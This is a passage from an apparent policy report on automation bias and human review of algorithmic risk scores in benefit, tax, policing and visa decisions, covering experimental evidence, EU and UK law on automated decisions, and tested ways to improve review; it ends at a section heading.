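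Manuals describe what caseworkers should do, not how often they accept the tool's output. Even a published acceptance rate would be as ambiguous as an override rate. Because caseworkers must give written reasons only when they disagree with the tool, managers can later read why a caseworker disagreed, but they have no written reasons to show whether one who agreed had considered the case at all.

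## Experiments on how officials use automated advice

Other researchers have run experiments like the Dutch test of visa labels, but with larger groups. They can decide in advance which advice is wrong, choose at random who sees it, and compare automated advice with the same advice from a person. Agency records rarely allow any of this. The drawback is that most experiments use invented cases, so a mistake harms nobody.

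Few recent experiments test how benefit, tax or border officials use automated advice. Knebelmann and colleagues studied property tax officials in Dakar, but their algorithm replaced the officials' discretion instead of advising them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with other civil servants, police officers, pilots, and staff in hiring and lending.

### Advice from an algorithm and advice from a person

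Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, cite work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc as a first experimental test of automation bias among public decision-makers. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert.

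| Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it fitted an ethnic stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 people | No | Yes, from either source |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that they had found no automation bias. Their comparison shows that participants did not give the algorithm special authority, but people can rely too much on any advice. If 40% of each group followed the prediction despite the evidence against it, the two groups would not differ.

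In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This selective adherence was about as strong when the advice came from an expert as when it came from an algorithm.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants for other reasons, or may have been careful to give acceptable survey answers. The experiment can't separate these explanations or show whether any effect of the scandal lasted.

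### Police officers and a predicted escape route

Selten and colleagues tested advice that agreed or conflicted with professional experience rather than ethnic stereotypes. In 2021, they sent a survey to about 400 Dutch police officers, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each scenario, officers chose between two locations to help close off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of them.

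The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which location would fit their experience. In the robbery scenario, this was the location near the motorway, because officers expected the robbers to escape in fast cars. The system recommended either that location or the other one, with or without an explanation. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Recommended location | Average trust without explanation | Average trust with explanation |
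|---|---|---|
| Fitted officers' experience | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Conflicted with it | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers' trust was an estimated 0.38 points higher for recommendations that fitted their experience than for those that conflicted with it (p = 0.003). Average trust in the conflicting recommendations was also above 4, the middle of the scale, so Selten and colleagues go too far when they write that officers "only" trust recommendations that fit their experience. Among officers who received no explanation, those given the fitting recommendation also reported more trust in technology generally, which may have raised their ratings.

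Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. Each additional point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of choosing the recommended location (p = 0.045). On that estimate, a difference of 0.38 points would raise an officer's chance of following the advice from 50% to just over 52%. Officers could also have chosen a recommended location because it matched their experience, since an officer who expects robbers to use the motorway would go there without any advice. The researchers left the group that received no recommendation out of the analysis, so their results don't show how many officers changed their minds because of the advice.

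Selten and colleagues conclude that officers' discretion could help to correct faulty recommendations. But the experiment did not establish where the suspects went. An officer who rejects the other location is correcting a mistake if robbers nearly always take the motorway, but is rejecting information that the police need if robbers have started to avoid the motorway because the police wait there.

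### Whether explanations helped

The explanations made no statistically significant difference to officers' trust. The estimated increase was 0.13 points (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.40), so the effect could still be as large as that of professional experience.

The content of the explanations may also have limited their effect. In the robbery scenario, the explanation for the location near the motorway was that robbers often flee that way, which most officers already believed. An explanation that gives the official something to check, such as an outdated address, could be more useful.

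Officials should trust right advice and doubt wrong advice, so more trust is not always an improvement. Suppose that 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and officials follow 80% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. They make 74 correct decisions. If a persuasive explanation raises both rates by 10 percentage points, they make 80 correct decisions, but they also follow 12 wrong recommendations instead of 10. If only half of the recommendations were right, officials would make 65 correct decisions with or without the explanation.

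Other experiments on explanations have produced conflicting results. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion article by researchers, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even though they received an explanation of how the algorithm worked and used the algorithm over several rounds. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports that explanations about fairness made decisions fairer. It measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the recommendations, including correct ones.

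*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) proposes that whether explanations help depends on the person, the task and the organisation. An explanation should help an officer decide whether to follow a recommendation, reject it or check it against other information. The Senegalese tax experiment fits this view to some extent, because risk indicators and records made inspectors more likely to start audits without clearly improving the results.

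### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory algorithm

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). Human resources staff chose whom to hire, and banking staff chose whom to lend to. None of them were reviewing benefit claims or other government cases, but the experiment is unusually informative because their choices had financial consequences and the researchers could compare decisions made with and without advice.

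The applicants were 528 real people who had already completed a task. Job applicants had added up numbers for five minutes, and loan applicants had decided how much of an investment's return to share with the lender. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money based on how one of the chosen applicants had performed.

The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work alone, with a "fair" algorithm, or with a "generic" one. The fair algorithm used age, education, income and an interview score. The generic one also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both algorithms showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

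Participants followed the generic algorithm as readily as the fair one, despite the warning, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the algorithm graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always accepting the advice, and those with an algorithm earned no more than those without one.

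Although weak, this influence changed who benefited. Without advice, participants favoured women over otherwise similar men. That gap disappeared with the fair algorithm, and with the generic algorithm, participants favoured men. The generic algorithm also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce nationality bias.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. Whether oversight makes discrimination worse depends on the comparison. Women did worse than if people had chosen without advice, but probably better than if the generic algorithm had chosen alone. If an algorithm picks the man in 80% of mixed pairs, and people follow it 55% of the time whichever applicant it recommends, they will pick the man in 53% of pairs. Likewise, if the algorithm picks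 the better applicant 80% of the time, people who follow it at that rate will pick the better applicant only 53% of the time.

Gaudeul and colleagues also report that people overrode the fair algorithm in favour of applicants they preferred, and followed the generic one more often when it shared their preferences. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair algorithm, the generic algorithm and no algorithm, which suggests a simpler explanation than selective adherence.

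Researchers need to know what people would choose without advice before they can say that people discount advice they dislike. Suppose a recruiter choosing between a German and an Italian candidate picks the German 60% of the time without advice, and advice shifts her choices by 5 percentage points toward the candidate it recommends. She will pick the German 65% of the time when the algorithm recommends the German, and 55% of the time when it recommends the Italian. She therefore follows 65% of the advice that matches her preference and only 45% of the advice that doesn't, although both kinds influence her equally.

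After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an algorithm. The interviewees were volunteers from private companies, but officials without guidance on when to override a score would face a similar difficulty, as caseworkers in Colorado did with scores in the middle of the range.

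### A second person at the controls

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a flight task in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) to test whether a second reviewer protects against automation bias. They compared people working alone with two-person crews. The task included an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave an instruction that other information contradicted.

Two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. If one person misses 40% of the problems that an aid fails to report, two people who err independently should both miss only 16%. The lack of improvement suggests that crew members' errors were strongly correlated. Each may have left the checking to the other, or both may have assumed that no alarm meant no problem. Related experiments with students and professional pilots also found that automation bias persisted in crews.

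These crews worked together and used the same aid, as a Colorado team does when it looks at one risk score, so the result is weak evidence of how a second official would perform when reviewing a case separately.

Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission, in which people followed a wrong instruction from the aid, but not errors of omission, in which they missed something because the aid did not alert them. If the same is true of risk scores, training could help officials reject false positives without helping them notice problems in unflagged cases. This would matter most in visa work, where officials also decide applications rated low-risk.

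The aid still improved performance when it worked properly. *Automation*, a report on the flight research, gives accuracy of about 89% with the aid and 84% without it. The researchers gave both groups the same events, so they could show that the aid caused the additional errors of omission. An agency that measures only average accuracy could see an improvement while officials become worse at noticing problems the system misses.

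Mosier, Skitka and Heers also tested whether holding professional pilots accountable for their performance reduced their errors, and found no significant effect. However, pilots who felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other information and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't prove that making pilots feel accountable would help.

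Pilots also sometimes remembered seeing expected information that had not been there. An official who writes up the reasons for a decision afterwards could similarly, in good faith, cite a document that was never in the file.

### When people improve on an algorithm

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI performed better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to outperform both when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

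Reviewers improve on an algorithm only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. The hypothetical algorithm below is right in 80 of 100 cases.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
| Has useful additional information | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 88 |
| Sees only what the algorithm used | 8 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 72 |

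Even the last reviewer has some ability to recognise errors, overturning 40% of the wrong recommendations and only 20% of the right ones. But right recommendations are four times as common, so the reviewer adds more errors than they correct. To improve on this algorithm, a reviewer must be more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the algorithm were right 95% of the time, the reviewer would have to be more than 19 times as likely.

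The meta-analysis is therefore less informative about systems whose flags are often wrong. When only 20% of flags are right, someone who drops flags at random clears four people who did nothing wrong for each real problem missed. A reviewer could improve the results much more, but accuracy is a poor measure of that improvement because closing every case would be right 80% of the time. An agency also has to decide how many missed problems it will accept to spare someone an unnecessary investigation.

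The relevant comparison also depends on the agency's current practice. If officials work without a score, the finding that people with AI usually outperform people alone is a reason to introduce one. For an agency that already uses a score and is considering adding reviewers, the comparison with the algorithm alone is more relevant.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree about automation bias partly because some participants have little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs and gave them unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. The four studies that didn't find automation bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their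 work. Three other studies with experts on realistic tasks found only weak automation bias.

The survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten, so its exact counts may be wrong. The studies also differed in their tasks as well as their participants. Most of those that found automation bias asked people to predict something, which is harder than recognising something already present. Benefit and tax officials may be experts, but they also make difficult judgements about facts they can't observe. Expertise alone may therefore not protect them from automation bias, and experienced pilots made automation errors too.

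Checking advice takes longer than accepting it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance. They also cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, whereas the accountability that Mosier and colleagues imposed on pilots did not. This may be because people care more about justifying a decision to others than about performing well for a researcher.

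How often advice is wrong affects how much attention people pay, as well as how useful their corrections can be. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people make less effort when an algorithm is more accurate, so a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions. He tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs with recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters given better recommendations put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those given worse ones. If officials respond the same way, an agency that improves its risk score could get less benefit from human review.

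People can adjust their trust in automated advice only if they learn when it was wrong, which is why the lack of feedback worried participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews. But the experiment described in The Parliament Magazine suggests that several rounds of practice may not be enough for people to make that adjustment. Benefit officials may have even less chance to learn, because nobody investigates the cases that reviewers drop.

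Access to additional information may explain much of the difference between the Joint Research Centre's participants and child protection staff in Allegheny County. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their algorithms to information that participants could also see. Participants who disagreed with an algorithm could weigh the same facts differently but couldn't find new ones, whereas staff in Allegheny County could look in a family's records. Such an experiment measures how well people weigh facts but provides little evidence of how well they investigate.

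### What short invented cases leave out

Participants in these experiments make far fewer decisions than officials do at work. Selten and colleagues gave each police officer up to three scenarios, the Dutch visa experiment used six cases and the Joint Research Centre used 12 pairs. Visa officials in Croydon had targets of up to 75 applications a day. An official who has seen thousands of mostly reliable ratings may stop checking them, even if they would have questioned the first few. Selten and colleagues themselves note that automation bias mainly occurs in fields with a long history of reliable systems.

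Short experiments also make wrong advice unusually easy to notice. If every case pairs a prediction with evidence that contradicts it, participants can guess that the contradiction matters. At work, a payslip that contradicts the prediction might be on page 40 of a file, and the official might already have read hundreds of files with nothing unusual in them. A survey that shows the payslip beside the prediction tests whether people will use the evidence, but not whether they would find it.

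As in the Dutch visa experiment, participants usually couldn't telephone anyone or ask for documents, so these studies exclude some of the best ways to correct a score. They also exclude reasons to accept one, such as a supervisor's dislike of overrides or the extra paperwork they require. These omissions have opposite effects, so it isn't safe to assume that people always correct more errors, or always fewer, in real cases than in experiments.

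The results also depend on who takes part. About 400 police officers received the survey, but only 152 responded, and they may have been more interested in technology or had more time than the others. Participants also know that researchers are watching, so an official who worries about appearing prejudiced might treat two invented applicants equally but still read a real applicant's documents with more suspicion.

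Field trials avoid some of these problems. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills could follow children in real cases, but they couldn't know in advance which scores were misleading. Their results show what happened when caseworkers had the tool, while an experiment with deliberately wrong advice can test whether people recognise a particular error. An agency could learn more by planting a few realistic test cases among officials' normal work, as long as they didn't delay real claims.

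## What the law requires of human review

Laws on human review mostly specify whether a person must take part in a decision, at what point and with what powers. They rarely require evidence that this person catches errors. In the European Union, the main rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, whose requirements for human oversight take effect from December 2027. Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU but rewrote the relevant article in 2025.

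### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. A law can make an exception if it also protects the rights of the people affected. Consent and contracts can also justify exceptions, but public bodies can seldom rely on them.

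Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), an opinion by the Dutch data protection authority, explains how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to tax and benefit agencies. Almost any choice a computer makes about a person can be a "decision", including the choice to flag a claim, but whether the ban applies depends on the consequences. Having to send more documents, wait a little longer or face a greater chance that the agency will find a mistake is not normally significant. An unannounced home visit that follows purely from an automated selection can be significant, as can repeated investigations or a risk label that the agency shares with other authorities.

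Before inspectors visit a flagged home, a person must therefore review the flag and be able to judge whether it is justified. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, this requires knowing how the selection rule works. If the computer's selection alone in effect determines which homes inspectors visit, and the official doesn't know how the rule works, the decision is fully automated. The Dutch childcare benefit officials never learned why a family had scored highly, so their check would probably have failed this test.

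The opinion gives the example of a rule that selects tax returns from first-time home owners because they often make mistakes. The official who examines such a return has to check whether that owner made one. This check addresses the main danger of profiling, which is that an agency treats a generalisation about a group as a fact about one person.

This requirement is awkward for agencies that hide the score to keep reviewers independent, as DWP does for advances. An official who doesn't know why the computer flagged a request can judge the request afresh but can't test the reason for the flag. Training staff in how the tool works would only partly solve this.

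### When the score is the decision

An official may have the power to disagree with a score but almost never use it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts, and banks used its scores when deciding on loans. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information.

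The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. According to *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a summary by the law firm TLT, the Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted, SCHUFA would not have had to give applicants the information required for Article 22 decisions.

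In a document published by the Dutch parliament, the government accepts that Article 22 can apply even when a human takes the final decision. In benefits cases, it may apply to some consequences of a score and not others. Suppose a score flags 1,000 claims. Officials order home visits in 970 cases, and after the visits they end 300 people's benefits. The score almost completely determines who gets a visit, so a court could treat the flag as an automated decision to visit. It doesn't determine who loses benefits, because that depends on what the inspectors find.

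This reasoning makes the override rate legally relevant, although the rate is weak evidence of how well reviewers judge cases. According to Green, regulators had already warned in guidance that decisions could count as solely automated if people agreed with the algorithm too often. An agency could respond by encouraging overrides, whether or not they were right.

Some countries allow decisions that fall under Article 22. Dutch law generally lets public bodies automate decisions, but not those based on profiling, so an agency would need a specific law to let a computer order home visits this way. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, accepts risk selection without such a law if significant consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. The agency must also assess the risk of discrimination beforehand and regularly afterwards, tell people about the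 selection, and prevent the risk label from automatically having other significant effects.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The article lists what overseers must, as far as appropriate, be able to do. The table applies this list to the file checker in the housing example.

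| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly | Know that the score uses a credit register that may be out of date |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Read the claimant's letters even though the score is high |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether 0.81 means an 81% chance of a problem |
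| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Close the case despite the score |
| Intervene or stop the system | Have the agency suspend scoring when a database returns false zeros |

Article 26 requires the agency to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 specifies what share of errors the overseer must catch. An agency could meet Article 14's requirement for awareness of automation bias with a training course, even if its staff continued to accept most wrong flags.

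The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data, such as facial recognition cameras. The agency may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because the two-person crews in the flight experiments missed as many problems as people working alone. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, which could exempt many of the public bodies most likely to use such systems.

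High-risk systems in welfare include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. This clearly covers a model that decides whether someone qualifies, but may not cover one that only selects recipients for investigation. In migration, the list includes tools that assess the risk a traveller poses or help officials examine visa and asylum applications. In policing, it includes tools that profile people during investigations or help assess their risk of offending. The Act bans predictions of crime that rest solely on profiling or personality traits.

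Many systems described in earlier sections could still fall outside these rules. The Act's preamble says that tools for tax and customs authorities to use in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. It also says that the definition of AI should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, which might leave out systems like Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS. Developers of some listed systems can claim an exemption for minor or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people.

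These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems that public authorities were already using may have longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave them until August 2030 to comply.

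### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, subject to Parliament's approval.

The test makes it harder for agencies to avoid the rules with a nominal review, but the rules are now weaker. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change, which took effect on 5 February 2026, as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Agencies can now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.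 If a court found a benefit agency's review nominal, a Dutch agency using profiling would need a specific law, while a British one might only need to offer the safeguards that apply to most decisions. As Green argues, such rights help people only if they know about them and can use them.

The rules are looser still for the security services. A decision by an intelligence service counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it would have had that opportunity, so those decisions would not count as entirely automated. Police forces can withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

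*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026), draft guidance from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what the ICO considers meaningful human involvement. A reviewer should examine every decision in time to affect it, consider the relevant data, understand the system and have the authority to change the result. Spot checks aren't enough, and someone who only designs the system or enters data doesn't count as a reviewer. That would rule out the human involvement in Hyon Pak's case in Michigan, where an employee typed in his answers and the computer decided.

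The same process can meet the requirement for meaningful human review in one person's case but not in another's. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs up successful candidates' applications but rejects others with a click because of a low automated score. The rejected candidates receive no meaningful review. A benefit agency might similarly read some files closely but stop other people's payments because of their scores.

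The ICO's guidance is still a draft and will inform a statutory code of practice (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### The Dutch regulator's questions to the tax authority

The Dutch guidance resembles the ICO's but covers working conditions in more detail. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says in *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) that officials need all the relevant data, including anything the person can add, and must be willing to go against the algorithm. Time pressure or a confusing system can make a decision count as solely automated even though an official took part. The ICO's list of criteria, which isn't meant to be exhaustive, doesn't mention time. An official in Croydon with under six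 minutes for a green visa application might therefore find it harder to satisfy the Dutch regulator than the ICO.

The document also summarises the tax authority's answers about more than 100 selection tools. The tax authority reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools and none for nearly 15%. It didn't know whether the rest had any. Lack of intervention is not always unlawful, because some selections have no significant consequences. But the tax authority had not yet established whether the intervention it reported was meaningful.

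It also had little evidence for many of its selection criteria. The criteria came from general experience for 40% of the tools and from statistical analysis for fewer than 10%. The regulator told the tax authority that it must be able to show that risk selection helps find more violations than random checks alone. It also recommended comparing the selected cases with a random sample to see whether any group was overrepresented. Both call for more evidence than Article 14 does, but they test the selection rather than the officials who review it.

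### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on human oversight from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials have discretion, and seven required oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assume abilities that people mostly lack. Officials can avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a token review, and when they have discretion, their overrides often make decisions worse. Meaningful oversight usually requires that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and consider all relevant information. In the studies he reviews, explanations often failed to improve decisions, and training did not eliminate automation bias.

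The task is also contradictory, because agencies adopt algorithms expecting them to predict better than officials, then ask those officials to recognise the wrong predictions. Green finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change sentences, in which case it needs to be reliable.

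His second objection is that requiring oversight makes faulty tools seem acceptable and shifts the blame for their mistakes. After facial recognition led to a Black man's wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had made mistakes, but the chief and the companies that supplied the system were responsible for putting it into use.

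Green therefore wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. They would first have to show that the decision is suitable for an algorithm and that the algorithm is trustworthy. They would then test whether people can oversee it, starting with experiments on laypeople and moving on to the officials who would use it. They could not adopt the algorithm without evidence that combining it with human oversight improves decisions. The public or an elected body would review each agency's report and decide whether to approve it, and the agency would keep monitoring overrides after launch.

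This would be a much better test than asking whether a human is involved, but laboratory experiments could miss how officials behave at work. The monitoring Green wants after launch would partly make up for that limitation if the agency also checked whether the overrides were right.

### What review can do without raising accuracy

Green's evidence comes largely from tasks in which people judge predictions, whereas a reviewer can also find out facts. A reviewer checking a file can notice a separation letter missing from the model's data without being better than the model at prediction. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, who could look up a family's records, corrected many of the tool's errors. He also accepts that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context.

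Human review can reduce the number of people wrongly penalised even when it doesn't improve average accuracy. Suppose a score flags 1,000 claims, of which 800 break the rules, and the agency would otherwise stop all 1,000 payments. A reviewer correctly clears 60 of the 200 legitimate claims but mistakenly clears 60 of the 800 that break the rules. The number of correct decisions stays at 800, while the number of people who wrongly lose their benefit falls from 200 to 140. If the agency can recover most of its overpayments but can't undo an eviction caused by a stopped payment, the review may be worthwhile. Review can also cause more harm at the same level of accuracy if reviewers mainly override the score to be stricter, as many American judges did when they detained people the algorithm would have released.

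Review can also preserve accountability. When an official has to give reasons for stopping a payment, the claimant can respond to them and a court can examine them, which is not possible with only a score of 0.81. The Court of Justice also raised this concern about air passenger data. But if the official had no time to read the file or no power to close the case, signing the decision only makes that official easier to blame. Accountability requires the agency's leaders to answer for the tool and for the conditions in which staff review its flags.

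Green doesn't want agencies simply to remove reviewers, so this reply is a weaker objection to his proposal than it might seem. It supports keeping people in the process for reasons other than accuracy, but doesn't justify adopting a poor score because someone will check it. An agency that says its reviewers find missing facts could record how often a letter, call or visit changed the result.

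## Changes to the review process that have been tested

Green argues that before agencies adopt a score, they should prove that reviewers improve decisions. Agencies that already use a score have the narrower problem of changing the review so that it corrects more mistakes, but few have properly tested ways to do this. The table sorts the main proposals by the strongest evidence for each.

| Change | Strongest evidence | Setting |
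|---|---|---|
| Hiding the score | Randomised trial, which favoured showing it | Child protection |
| Judging the case before seeing the score | Transcripts of meetings, with no comparison | Child protection |
| Mixing in randomly chosen cases | In use, but with no published test of its effect on reviewers | Benefit advances |
| Feedback on past decisions | Checks before and after, with no comparison group | Student support |
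| Test cases with known answers | Routine practice elsewhere | Airport security |
| A second reviewer who doesn't see the first result | Repeated judgements of the same prints | Fingerprint examination |
| Limits on caseload | Indirect, from research on time pressure | Mostly outside government |
| Written reasons for agreeing | Recommended only | None |

### When the official sees the score

An official can read the file and record a provisional decision before opening the score. The score then can't influence the first reading, which should reduce automation bias.

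Having officials judge a case before they see the score may only replace automation bias with selective adherence, though, since the Douglas County teams worked in roughly this order and usually explained away scores they disagreed with. A simple, direct test would be to withhold the score in a random half of cases until the official enters a provisional decision, and to show it from the start in the rest.

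An agency also needs a record of provisional decisions to measure whether seeing the score improves officials' decisions. Suppose officials change 60 of 1,000 decisions after seeing the score, and investigations show that 35 of the changes were right and 25 were wrong. That is a net gain of ten correct decisions, which could easily be due to chance. Entering provisional decisions takes little time, but some officials may become attached to a first view that was wrong.

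Hiding the score altogether prevents officials from counting it twice, once when it is used to select a case and again when they read an ambiguous letter as suspicious because the score is high. But the only good trial in public administration, by Grimon and Mills, found that showing the score worked better. The teams in that trial had only minutes to decide, so the case for hiding the score is probably stronger later in the process, when officials such as Allegheny County's home investigators have time to gather their own information. Nobody seems to have tested hiding it at that stage.

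The main drawback is that the official can't check the reason for the flag, and the Dutch data protection authority expects that check before a home visit. One compromise, also untested, would be to show the official the fact that needs checking, such as an address that differs between two registers, but not the risk score.

DWP combines hidden ratings with a random control group, so a referral doesn't always mean that the model flagged the claim. How much this helps depends on the ratio of flagged to random claims. In the worked example at the start, 20% of flagged claims are wrong, compared with 2% of all claims. If officials receive nine flagged claims for every random one, they can expect about 18% to be wrong, so a referral is still nearly as strong a sign of an error. With equal numbers the figure falls to 11%, but officials have twice as many claims to review as they would with flagged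 claims alone. A small random group is therefore more useful for measuring the process than for changing how officials think.

### Test cases with known answers

Airport security staff look at X-ray images of thousands of bags and hardly ever see a bomb. To keep them alert, software adds an artificial image of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener marks the threat or misses it, and the software then shows that it was a test. Managers can use the results to measure how often screeners miss threats, which they can't do with real bags alone.

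The closest equivalent in government is work where officials approve nearly everything. A visa official in Croydon with a target of 75 green applications a day could receive one test application with a forged bank statement, which would add a little over 1% to the work. To test how officials handle false positives, an agency could insert a file with a high score and, deep inside it, a letter that explains what raised the score. It would need both kinds of test, because officials who expect only forgeries may start to suspect everyone.

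The tests would measure an office's miss rate more precisely than any one official's, and a ranking of individuals based on a few months of tests would mostly reflect luck. If officials miss 20% of the forgeries, one official's measured rate over 20 test cases has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. For 20 officials with 400 test cases between them, the margin is about 4 points, or somewhat more if the officials differ greatly.

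Inserting a picture of a gun into an airport scan is also much easier than inventing a believable benefit file, which needs letters and matching entries in several databases. An official who telephones the claimant's employer will discover that it doesn't exist. Old cases with changed names would be more realistic, but the agency's original answer might be wrong. The airport method therefore suits desk checks much better than interviews or visits, and it has not yet been shown to help officials who review risk scores.

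### A second reviewer who starts afresh

A second reviewer helps most when they don't know the first reviewer's conclusion. Fingerprint examiners who judged the same prints separately caught one another's false matches, while flight crews working side by side did no better than individuals.

It is hard to hide the first decision from reviewers when every case they check had the same outcome. In 2018 Norway's state student loan fund, Lånekassen, re-examined every application from the previous year in which it had refused support for study abroad because the course didn't qualify. Lånekassen's *Årsrapport 2018* reports no errors. That may be right, but every file was a refusal, so the checkers knew the first decision before they opened it. The finding would have been more convincing if the check had included some approved applications and the original decision had been removed from every file.

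Two separate readings also make it possible to estimate roughly how many problems both reviewers missed. Suppose two officials read the same flagged claims. Investigators later confirm a problem in 80 of the claims the first official kept and in 75 of those the second kept, including 60 that both kept. The second official caught 60 of the first one's 80, or 75%. If the second official also caught 75% of the problems that the first one dropped, there were 100 in total, and both officials missed five. The true number is higher if the two tend to miss the same cases, so five is best treated as a minimum.

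This change requires a second reading of every file. An agency could limit the second reading to decisions that are hard to undo, such as ending a benefit, and to a random tenth of the rest.

### Reasons, time and feedback

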